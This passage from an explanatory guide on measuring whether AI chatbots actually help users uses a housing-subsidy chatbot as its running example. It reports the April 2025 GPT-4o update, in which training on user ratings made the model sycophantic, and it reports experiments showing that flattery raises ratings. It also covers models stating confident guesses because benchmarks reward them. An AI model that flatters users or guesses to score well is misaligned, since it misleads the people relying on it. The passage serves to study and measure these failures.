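| Wellbeing | Whether she worries less about rent and keeps her home | Surveys over months, with a comparison group | So much else affects it that a useful chatbot may show no effect |

The easiest measures to collect come from records the system already keeps, and these mostly describe the conversation, not what happens to the tenant afterward. A tenant who hears that she probably qualifies may press the thumbs-up button at once. If the chatbot was wrong, the refusal letter arrives six weeks later, when she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

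The office can still use ratings from day to day if it checks them against the outcome on a sample. It might follow up 200 tenants and compare the decisions of those who gave a thumbs-up with those of tenants who gave a thumbs-down. If both groups decided equally well, the ratings mostly measure how pleasant the chatbot is. The office should also track one or two possible side effects, such as the time tenants spend, since a chatbot could improve decisions by asking 60 questions but take too long.

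### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

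OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

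Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal from their ratings probably made the model even more agreeable. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

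Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their behaviour with that of other users. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because of the users' response.

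The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning those same ratings. A test of this kind mostly confirms that the training raised the ratings. To find out whether the training helped anyone, OpenAI would have needed to measure something the training had not rewarded.

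The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over bad behaviour even if A/B tests look good.

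In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people eventually discover that the advice was bad. But if a chatbot wrongly discourages a tenant from applying, she may never learn that she qualified and could remain satisfied for years.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

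Later experiments support OpenAI's suspicion about user ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered conflicts with others and received AI replies that either sided with them or did not. They rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 0.62 points higher. They also trusted the model's competence more (by 0.44 points), trusted its morals more (by 0.55), and were more willing to use it again (by 0.76).

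The sycophantic replies also made people surer that they were in the right, by 2.12 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.43 points. When participants discussed a conflict with a model, the same effects appeared but were smaller, at 1.03 and 0.49 points. A company that tracked ratings, trust and return visits would have seen all three improve, even though users had become less likely to apologize to the other person in the conflict.

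People reported these intentions right after the exchange, and nobody checked whether they had reconciled a week later. Some participants may also have been in the right, in which case greater confidence did no harm. Sycophancy also added less to people's willingness to return to the chatbot when it wrote in a more human way.

Ratings of personal advice are the hardest to check against anything else, because a quarrel has no equivalent of the housing officer's ruling. Personal advice is also where at least one developer has found the most sycophancy. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described both as exceptions. On factual questions such as eligibility, the related danger is that a model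 drops a correct answer when the user objects.

### What developers now say and measure

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) puts less weight on time spent or clicks than on whether users "leave the product having done what you came for". OpenAI adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that it was working on ways to measure lasting benefit as well as people's immediate reaction to a reply, referring to the GPT-4o episode.

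As a goal, this is close to what the tenant needs. But OpenAI also says in the statement that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It argues that its interests match the user's, since people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe. That is true of some help, but in the sycophancy experiments, flattery also made people more willing to return, so OpenAI can't tell from return visits whether ChatGPT helped people or flattered them. The statement gives no figures for how often people finish what they came to do.

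Fifteen months later OpenAI published *LifeVal*, which comes closer to this goal. It is a benchmark of everyday tasks, from finding childcare to government paperwork. The fullest independent account is Park's (박, 2026) *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, written in Korean. OpenAI began with surveys of how people spend their days, then asked 3,995 people how much they would want an assistant's help with various tasks. The final 169 tasks include house-hunting in a Pennsylvania county and filling in a Texas application for food assistance, which is much like applying for the rent subsidy.

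Scores rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Most of the rise came with GPT-5.4, which scored 73.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored only 0.6 points higher than GPT-5.6. At their highest settings, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at an estimated $9.65 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% at an estimated $20.04. The score is an average reward over repeated attempts and may include partial credit for unfinished work, so, as Park points out, a score of 80.6% doesn't mean that the model completed 80.6% of the tasks.

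Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as Yang (杨, 2026) notes in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, they lack the full set of tasks, the scoring code, the margins of error and a reproducible ranking. Without margins of error, a gain of 0.6 points could be due to chance. No one can tell how another company's model would do, or whether the scores would hold outside the United States, where the published examples are set.

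Some details come from a Chinese news report on OpenAI's accompanying paper, 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！* (2026). It gives different totals, 148 tasks and more than 3,800 people, without explaining the difference. According to the report, two graders based on GPT-5.6 score the work, one checking that the model completed the task and the other looking for cheating, and human experts review it in at least three rounds. GPT-5.6 is also one of the models under test, and AI judges can favour their own output. Human review may correct for this, but outsiders can't see how often the reviewers overruled the graders.

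In the same report, wrong information or advice remained GPT-6 Astra's main failing, and scores fell sharply when the researchers removed background about the user from the task. LifeVal supplies that background, partly from past chats, but a tenant may be using the chatbot for the first time and not know which facts matter. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to what a model can do with a well-documented case than to what a new user will get from the model.

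凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI chose tasks by how much people would pay for help, and put the total for American consumers at $1.7 trillion a year. This is a poor way to value help with a rent subsidy, because the people who need it most have the least to spend. OpenAI's paper notes that many poor households give up benefits because of the paperwork.

### Good conduct and good effects

A system can finish a task and still treat the user badly, for example by encouraging her to depend on it. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) try to measure how models treat users in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The project, led from MIT, has 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric is something a model might do in a conversation, classed as good or bad for the user. Guiding a student towards her own solution, for instance, counts as good.

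The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, six for each combination of metric and model, and had an AI judge score them. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding undesirable behaviour and 15.9 points for showing desirable behaviour. A buyer who compared the models only on how helpful they were would miss most of the difference between them.

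Despite its name, the benchmark scores how models behave, since no real users took part. Anyone proposing a metric has to cite earlier research linking the behaviour to its effect on people. The metric is therefore only as good as that research, which may have involved different people or older systems. In cases that experts reviewed, their majority view matched the AI judge's 83.3% of the time. This is evidence that the judge recognises the behaviour, but it doesn't show how the behaviour affects people.

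The same limit applies to the benchmark for mental health conversations that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Expert advice makes it more likely that a high-scoring reply is a good one, but it would take a study of the people who receive the replies to find out whether they feel or cope better afterwards.

A small study shows how much a judge's preference can differ from users' experience. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), Garg, Fu and colleagues adapted a model to support people aged 18 to 25 who look after a sick relative or friend. Wellbeing experts preferred the adapted version for its warmth and practical advice, and an AI judge preferred it to the original in 85% of the pairs where the judge chose a winner. The researchers then gave each version to 45 young carers. Those with the adapted version were more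 likely to call its replies too brief and practical, and said it favoured advice over emotional support. Those with the original found it more emotional, but also polite and not much use.

Garg and colleagues conclude that such tools need more emotional depth. The users' complaints alone don't establish this, because a carer could find a reply curt and still get the help she needed from it. Whether the adapted version was better depends on whether it was meant to comfort carers or to help them solve problems. The researchers had asked for both, in concise replies.

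### A finished task and a learned skill

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that models did worst at supporting learning, showing the desirable behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoiding the undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. There is also evidence about real learners in schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues published in November, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 met the review's standard for showing cause and effect.

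The review separates using AI to produce work, such as drafting an essay, from using it to understand new material. Students who produce work with AI often do better while they have it and worse, or no better, without it. American college students who used AI mainly to draft their essays handed in better ones, but had no advantage when they later wrote one without it. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI, then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. AI helped these students if the outcome measure is the essay or the presentation, but not if it is what they learned, and the students in Brazil learned less with it.

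One study in the review found signs of the same problem in ordinary use. Students on an online mathematics platform can easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but problems that depend on a graph are harder to copy. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems in supervised tests, where using AI would have been difficult. The researchers didn't observe students using AI, but this is the pattern one would expect if some had used it to skip the practice. The change would have looked like progress if the platform had measured completed exercises or time saved.

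Using AI to understand material has better but mixed results. Several tools produced immediate gains in learning, and in some American studies the gains were still there three days to a week later. Other tools did no better than ordinary reading or practice software. Schwartz reported in Education Week (*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, 2026) that some uses were more promising than others but almost all came with caveats. One is that most of the student studies took place in colleges and universities, so primary schools should be careful about applying the findings.

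Studies need to measure learning directly, because students can be more satisfied with an AI system without learning more from it. In studies from the United States and Germany, undergraduates thought more highly of AI support or found the work easier, but did not learn more. Students also rated AI feedback as clearer and more motivating than their teachers' feedback in studies where both led to similar learning.

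A system can also help its user while harming someone else. In the March edition of the review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that AI cut the time teachers spent planning lessons without lowering the quality of the lessons. But Walker and colleagues report a newer study in which giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence. A school that only surveyed or timed its teachers would have missed this. The housing office has a similar reason to consider people other than the tenant using the system, since needless applications delay other people's payments.

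The tenant doesn't need to learn the income rules if the chatbot can apply them correctly. But if the office reclaims money from anyone who fails to report a pay rise during the year, she needs to remember that rule long after the conversation, and the office should ask a sample of tenants about it a few months later. A charity worker who handles such cases every day needs to keep more skill in applying the rules herself, because tenants will bring her the cases that the chatbot gets wrong.

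## Testing on the questions and images that users bring

The housing office has decided to judge its chatbot by whether tenants make the right decision about applying, and it now needs test questions. The staff could write some in an afternoon, but they know the rules and would write questions like "What is the income limit for a household of four?" A tenant is more likely to type "my hours got cut do i still get the rent thing". A chatbot could handle every question the staff wrote but few of the ones tenants type.

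### Collecting the questions

Before the launch, the office can find real questions in its emails, its notes of helpline calls and the searches people make on its website. After the launch, it can add the chatbot's own logs. It should draw the questions at random, because people who pick them by hand tend to choose the clear ones. It should remove names and addresses but should not correct spelling mistakes or fill in missing facts. Sometimes the right reply to a vague question is to ask for more detail, and the answer key should list that as the correct reply.

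Tests need broad questions because a model may state a rule correctly when asked about it directly but omit it when answering a broader question. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about American elections. Utah requires voters to write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

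A random sample will contain few people from small groups. If one tenant in ten writes in Spanish, a sample of 300 questions has only about 30 in Spanish. The office can instead test 150 in each language and weight the results by each language's share of tenants. Suppose 6 of the English answers (4%) and 18 of the Spanish ones (12%) contain a serious error. The rate across all tenants is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%, whereas pooling the 300 answers without weighting would give 8%.

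The test also needs questions about facts that change, such as this year's income limits, and its answer key needs a date and an official source for each answer. In Arizona, voters whose signature does not match their records have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Five of the six models gave an older deadline of five business days. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions fully right, which led de la Fuente and colleagues to suspect that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the gap there probably came from differences between the models. Similarly, if every model quotes last year's income limit on the housing office's test, an old leaflet may still be on the office's website.

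### Grading errors by the harm they could do

A grader who marks answers only right or wrong will count a misspelt street name and a missed deadline as equal. The office could use grades like these:

| Grade | What happens if the tenant follows the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Nothing | It uses the subsidy's old name |
| Minor | She loses time | It sends her for a payslip she does not need |
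| Costly | She loses some money | It omits the lease from the list of papers, and her award starts a month late |
| Serious | She goes without the subsidy | It tells her she does not qualify when she does |

An answer can do harm even if every sentence in it is true, as the lease example shows. De la Fuente and colleagues had a separate grade, "incomplete", for answers that were correct at their core but could still leave a voter who followed them with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete, about 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate.

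ISD says that 12% of the answers could meaningfully mislead voters, a figure that excludes incomplete answers. By its definition, an incomplete answer could also cause someone to lose their vote. But the examples show that some incomplete answers omitted only useful extra details. The share of answers that could do real harm is therefore between 12% and 29%.

Other audits depend just as heavily on what the graders count as a failure. The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for a nonprofit, in a study that Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises from a report by the American broadcaster NPR. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a test of four chatbots by Forum AI. The EBU's *News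 Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study of answers about the news by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Each audit yields at least two failure rates:

| Audit | Narrower definition of failure | Broader definition of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Square, voting questions (Bot Mutiny) | Could mislead a voter: 5.9% | Outdated or inaccurate: 13.9% |
| ISD, voting questions in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | Outdated or inaccurate: 12% | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete: 29% |
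| News questions (EBU) | Significant inaccuracy: 20% | Any significant problem: 45% |
| Forum AI, election questions (Bloomberg Government) | Factual error: 36% | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources: 90% |

The broader definition more than doubles the rate in every case. The two audits of voting questions found similar rates under the definition they share (13.9% and 12%). The gap between 5.9% and 29% comes from comparing rates under different definitions.

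The harm also depends on who could suffer it. In the EBU study, the most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. A false attribution can damage a broadcaster's reputation, but a reader who never opens the source may still come away with the right facts. For that reader, the 20% figure for accuracy problems is more informative. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that one group of health researchers called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment.

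A falling error rate can also hide omissions. The nonprofit States United collected nearly a thousand AI answers from users in six swing states over two rounds. CyberScoop reports that in 2025, 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors. In 2026 the testers found no factual errors, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, which voters cannot notice unless they already know who is running.

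### How the choice of questions moves the error rate

For the EBU study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked four assistants, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" The broadcasters used the free versions and collected the answers in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, judging each by the facts on the day it was given. Three of the assistants told at least one broadcaster that Francis, who had died in April, was still Pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

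Several choices probably made the assistants look better than they would to someone following the day's news. The organisers favoured questions that many broadcasters had already covered. They also fixed the list early, so it contained few breaking stories, which assistants handle badly. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The wording of the questions may have made the assistants look worse. Each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary readers seldom do and which gave the assistant an extra chance to get its sources wrong.

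The share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. An auditor could therefore make the same assistants look much better or worse by choosing more questions of one kind. The study covers 2,709 answers to only 30 questions, and a different 30 might have given a noticeably different overall share.

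Companies have since replaced the models tested, but the EBU was still citing these results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants had already been improving in the BBC's own part of the work, where the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every county in the United States, then checked more than 3,000 of the guides. Every voter had a race for the House of Representatives on the ballot, but 48% of the guides left out the address's congressional district. Of those that included a district, 22% had the wrong one, so about 41% of all the guides had the right one.

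*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) ran under the words "a nearly 48-percent error rate", a figure that counts non-answers as errors. A wrong answer can do more harm than a non-answer, because a voter given the wrong district may spend an evening comparing candidates she cannot vote for, while a voter given no district can look it up. But counting only wrong answers would make some chatbots look better than they are. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts because they rarely gave a district at all. An auditor should report right answers, wrong answers and non-answers separately.

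Sampling by county also affects the result. If each county counts equally, a rural county with a few thousand people has as much weight as Los Angeles County. Many rural counties lie within a single district, while large cities are split among several. The typical voter's address may therefore be harder to match to a district than an address in the typical county, and the Post's figure could be too low for voters as a whole. But websites with reliable local information may be scarcer in rural areas. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT took the wrong district from a largely AI-written site.

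NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots only on false claims. It takes ten that are spreading online and words each in three ways to imitate different kinds of user. In August 2025, chatbots repeated the falsehood 35% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*. Over the previous year, the share of questions they left unanswered had fallen from 31% to zero, and NewsGuard attributes much of the rise in false answers to this change. The 35% rate applies to questions about current falsehoods and is a poor guide to how chatbots answer other questions, such as when the polls close.

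Newer models did far better on the leading questions in ISD's test, which also began from false or misleading claims. They rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and supported it in about 1%. But the claims were also easier, since many were old controversies that journalists had already debunked at length. The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fakes and false claims that were still circulating and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days, but others were still wrong after Full Fact published its own check. The count shows that current models still make such errors, but it is not an error rate, and Full Fact picked claims that were already fooling people.

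*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots were less likely than the search engines to pass on the falsehoods uncritically, and they also did better than the AI summaries that appear above search results. As in the medical trial, how a chatbot compares with what people would otherwise use matters more to them than its error rate alone.

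The housing office should include some questions of this kind, since tenants hear rumours that the money has run out or that applying will affect their immigration status. It should report the results separately from those of the random sample, so that nobody mistakes them for the chatbot's usual performance.

### The same question in another language or from another person

ISD asked six models 15 ordinary questions and 5 leading ones for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. An AI model checked the answers to the ordinary questions against a key that the researchers had written from official sources, and seven analysts then assigned the grades. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

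| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Omissions accounted for about 64% of the overall drop. Spanish speakers usually got the main fact but more often weren't told the deadline or exception they needed to act on it. Outdated and inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so brevity does not explain the gap. The question "Can I vote by mail?" had one of the worst results, with 77% of answers complete in English and 42% in Spanish.

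These rates are not estimates for the whole country. De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely. They also queried five of the six models through the API, and the answers voters get in the chat window may be worse, as Wang and colleagues found on other questions. Each model answered each question once. The comparison between languages is more reliable than the rates, because the states and questions were the same in both languages.

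Who the user claims to be can also change the answer. Cochrane, a research network, publishes reviews in which experts search for all the trials on a medical question and keep those that meet set criteria. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots would find the same trials. They put the questions from 20 reviews, all published after the models' training data ended, to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each question as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, changing only the opening words, and ran each version four times per model, which gave 720 answers.

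On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies the experts included. The average was 36.1% for answers to patients, 38.6% for answers to clinicians and 42.8% for answers to researchers. When Liu and colleagues pooled the answers, 43 of these studies appeared only in answers to researchers and 4 only in answers to patients.

The choice of chatbot mattered much more. GPT-5.5 found 63.1% of the studies, Claude 37.0% and Gemini 17.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general benchmark, they ranked in the reverse order when tested without tools, though their scores were only three points apart. All three were more likely to cite large trials. If one trial was twice as large as another, the odds that at least one answer would cite it were 50% higher.

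Liu and colleagues did not check whether the chatbots' conclusions were right, so their experiment doesn't prove that patients got worse advice. A patient also rarely needs every trial. Gemini cited only about four studies per answer, but 69% of them were on the experts' list, the highest share of the three chatbots. The prompts also told the chatbots not to use existing reviews, though the Cochrane review itself would often be the best source for a patient who wants to know if a treatment works. The experiment does show that a few words about the user can change the answer she gets. The housing office should ask some of its questions twice, once as a tenant and once as a charity worker, and check that both get the same ruling.

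### Photographs taken by blind people

The blind man who wants to know the strength of his tablets also sends a kind of photograph that standard tests lack. For years, researchers tested vision systems mainly on pictures from the web. Sighted people had taken them, so the subject was usually sharp and in the frame. Other sighted people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so the answers were usually visible. The blind man cannot check his photograph before sending it. It may be blurred or dark, his thumb may cover the label, or the label may be on the other side of the box.

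In 2018, Danna Gurari and colleagues released VizWiz, the first large set of questions about images to come from blind people, who had used a phone app to photograph something and ask about it aloud. The set contains more than 31,000 questions, each with answers from ten online workers. The workers judged more than a quarter of the questions unanswerable from the picture. Models trained on the standard pictures did badly on the VizWiz questions.

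A test should include pictures that can't be answered, because a model that guesses will look much better without them. Suppose blind users send 300 photographs of boxes, and 80 don't show the label the user asks about. A model that reads 95% of the other 220 correctly and invents an answer for all 80 is right 209 times. It scores 95% if the tester leaves out those 80 and 70% if she keeps them. The right reply to those 80 is that the label isn't visible, ideally with advice to turn the box or move the phone back. The tester should also count how often the model rejects readable pictures, because a system can be too strict, as an eye-screening system was in Thai clinics.

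VizWiz has gaps too. Its creators removed pictures that showed personal information, which probably excluded some prescriptions and bills, where mistakes matter most. The pictures also come from phones of a decade or more ago. Someone building a medicine reader today should collect new photographs from blind volunteers, with their consent, and grade a misread dose as far more serious than a misread brand name.

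Users also ask questions that a clear picture cannot answer. A screenshot of an explosion does not show where or when it happened, which is often what people want to know. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches with screenshots from misleading videos, including some that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. For at least ten of the clips, Google's AI summary did not indicate that anything was wrong. Full Fact chose videos it already knew were misleading, so the result doesn't give an error rate for ordinary pictures. But a model could correctly describe everything visible in such a screenshot and still leave the user believing a false story.

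### How many answers to check

Suppose the housing office grades 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no serious error. The true rate of serious errors could still be above zero. If a proportion p of all answers contain a serious error, the chance that 300 random answers contain none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A chatbot with a 1% error rate would therefore pass the test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

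Statisticians usually take the rate at which this chance falls to 5% as the upper limit. For n answers without an error, it is roughly

p = 3 / n

If 300 test answers contain no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is 1%. At 100,000 answers a year, that result is consistent with up to 1,000 serious errors from the chatbot. There may be far fewer, or none, but the office has no evidence of that yet. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 100 errors a year, the office would need to test 3,000 answers and find no serious errors. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

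The limit for each group of users depends on how many answers the office checked for that group. If only 60 of the 300 answers were in Spanish and none had a serious error, up to 5% of all Spanish answers could still have one. The same caution applies to published audits. ISD's scores for one model in one state rest on 30 answers, so small differences between states mean little.

The formula assumes that the office drew the answers at random from the ones tenants will get and that the graders missed nothing. Three hundred rewordings of the same 30 questions give much weaker evidence than 300 separate questions. A new version of the model or a new set of rules makes the old result less relevant, so the office has to test again.

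If an officer needs five minutes for each answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours. An AI grader can do a first pass, as in ISD's audit, but it may overlook the same errors as the chatbot. Officers should therefore check all the answers it flags and a random sample of those it passes. Extra questions about the most dangerous situations, such as irregular wages or a recent eviction notice, will reveal serious errors faster than a purely random sample. The office can use these questions to find and fix errors, but it needs the random sample to estimate how often tenants will encounter one.

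## Deciding when the system should answer, ask or decline

The housing office can test its chatbot on real questions to learn how often it is wrong. It can then reduce that error rate without a better model by letting the chatbot ask for a missing fact or decline, instead of answering every message. Researchers call declining "abstention" and the share of cases the system answers its "coverage". Declining every message would avoid misleading tenants but would not help them, so the office needs a rule for when an answer is worth the risk.

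### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs her c points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected value is

p − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%. An ordinary benchmark gives no points for either a wrong answer or a blank. Wrong answers therefore carry no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

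Changing c can reverse a ranking. Suppose a well-calibrated model can answer 70 of 100 questions with 95% confidence and the other 30 with 50%.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Value when c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 81.5 | 18.5 | 0 | −85 |
| Answer only the 70 | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30 | +35 |

A benchmark would rank the model that answers everything 15 points higher. Its users would be better off with no chatbot at all.

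The value of c can also depend on what the answer tells the user to do. The housing office estimates that a needless application costs $120 and a missed subsidy costs $3,600. If a tenant would otherwise apply, telling her not to saves $120 if she doesn't qualify and loses $3,600 if she does. That makes c 30, so the chatbot should be about 97% sure that a tenant doesn't qualify before telling her not to apply. If she would otherwise not apply, telling her to apply gains $3,600 if she qualifies and wastes $120 if she doesn't, so a chance of about 3% that she qualifies is enough. A single threshold for both answers would be too strict about encouraging tenants or too lax about discouraging them.

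The rule assumes that the user loses nothing when the system declines. If she loses d points, perhaps because she then has to wait in a telephone queue, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (1 + c). With c at 9 and d at 1, it is 80% instead of 90%. Even when d is zero, a threshold set too high makes users worse off. If the office set it at 96%, the model in the table would decline all 100 questions, and its users would miss out on the 35 points.

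### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of the problem on tests that don't penalize wrong guesses. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce text like that in a vast collection. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is harder than sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly, a model makes errors at least twice as often as it would sort statements wrongly. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned.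 If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, shows the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

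| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, had higher accuracy than the newer one, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model still answered too often for most purposes. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, so even with a penalty of only 1 point per error, its users would lose slightly more than they gained.

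Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the rule above, used to calculate the penalty from the threshold. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9, and one of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2). Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to use this scoring, because a few special tests for hallucination would have little influence beside the many that reward guessing.

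They acknowledge that the scheme treats all errors as equally bad and has no place for a reply that hedges or asks a question. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with how the system is used and who uses it. This variation is much less of an obstacle for a housing office whose system has one use and known users.

A more serious objection is that "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that benchmarks reward guessing but doesn't test how much this causes models to guess. OpenAI's own figures suggest that the effect is limited, since its newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers while most leaderboards still counted only accuracy. Developers can evidently reduce guessing when they want to, and new scoring would keep them from losing rank for it.

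### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The proposal also depends on models acting on the threshold they are given. Kalai and colleagues have since tried the proposal on four leading models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that these models declined more often as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

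Moon tested smaller open models on 1,000 short factual questions and found that the wording of the instructions affected abstention far more than the confidence threshold for answering did. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon gave them a proposed answer and the probability that it was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

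An abstention rate of 91% withheld many right answers, because the same models were right on between 35% and 61% of the questions when Moon forced them to answer. A builder who saw only the abstention rate might mistake it for a sign of care. Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, which questions it answers and whether its decisions change with the threshold.

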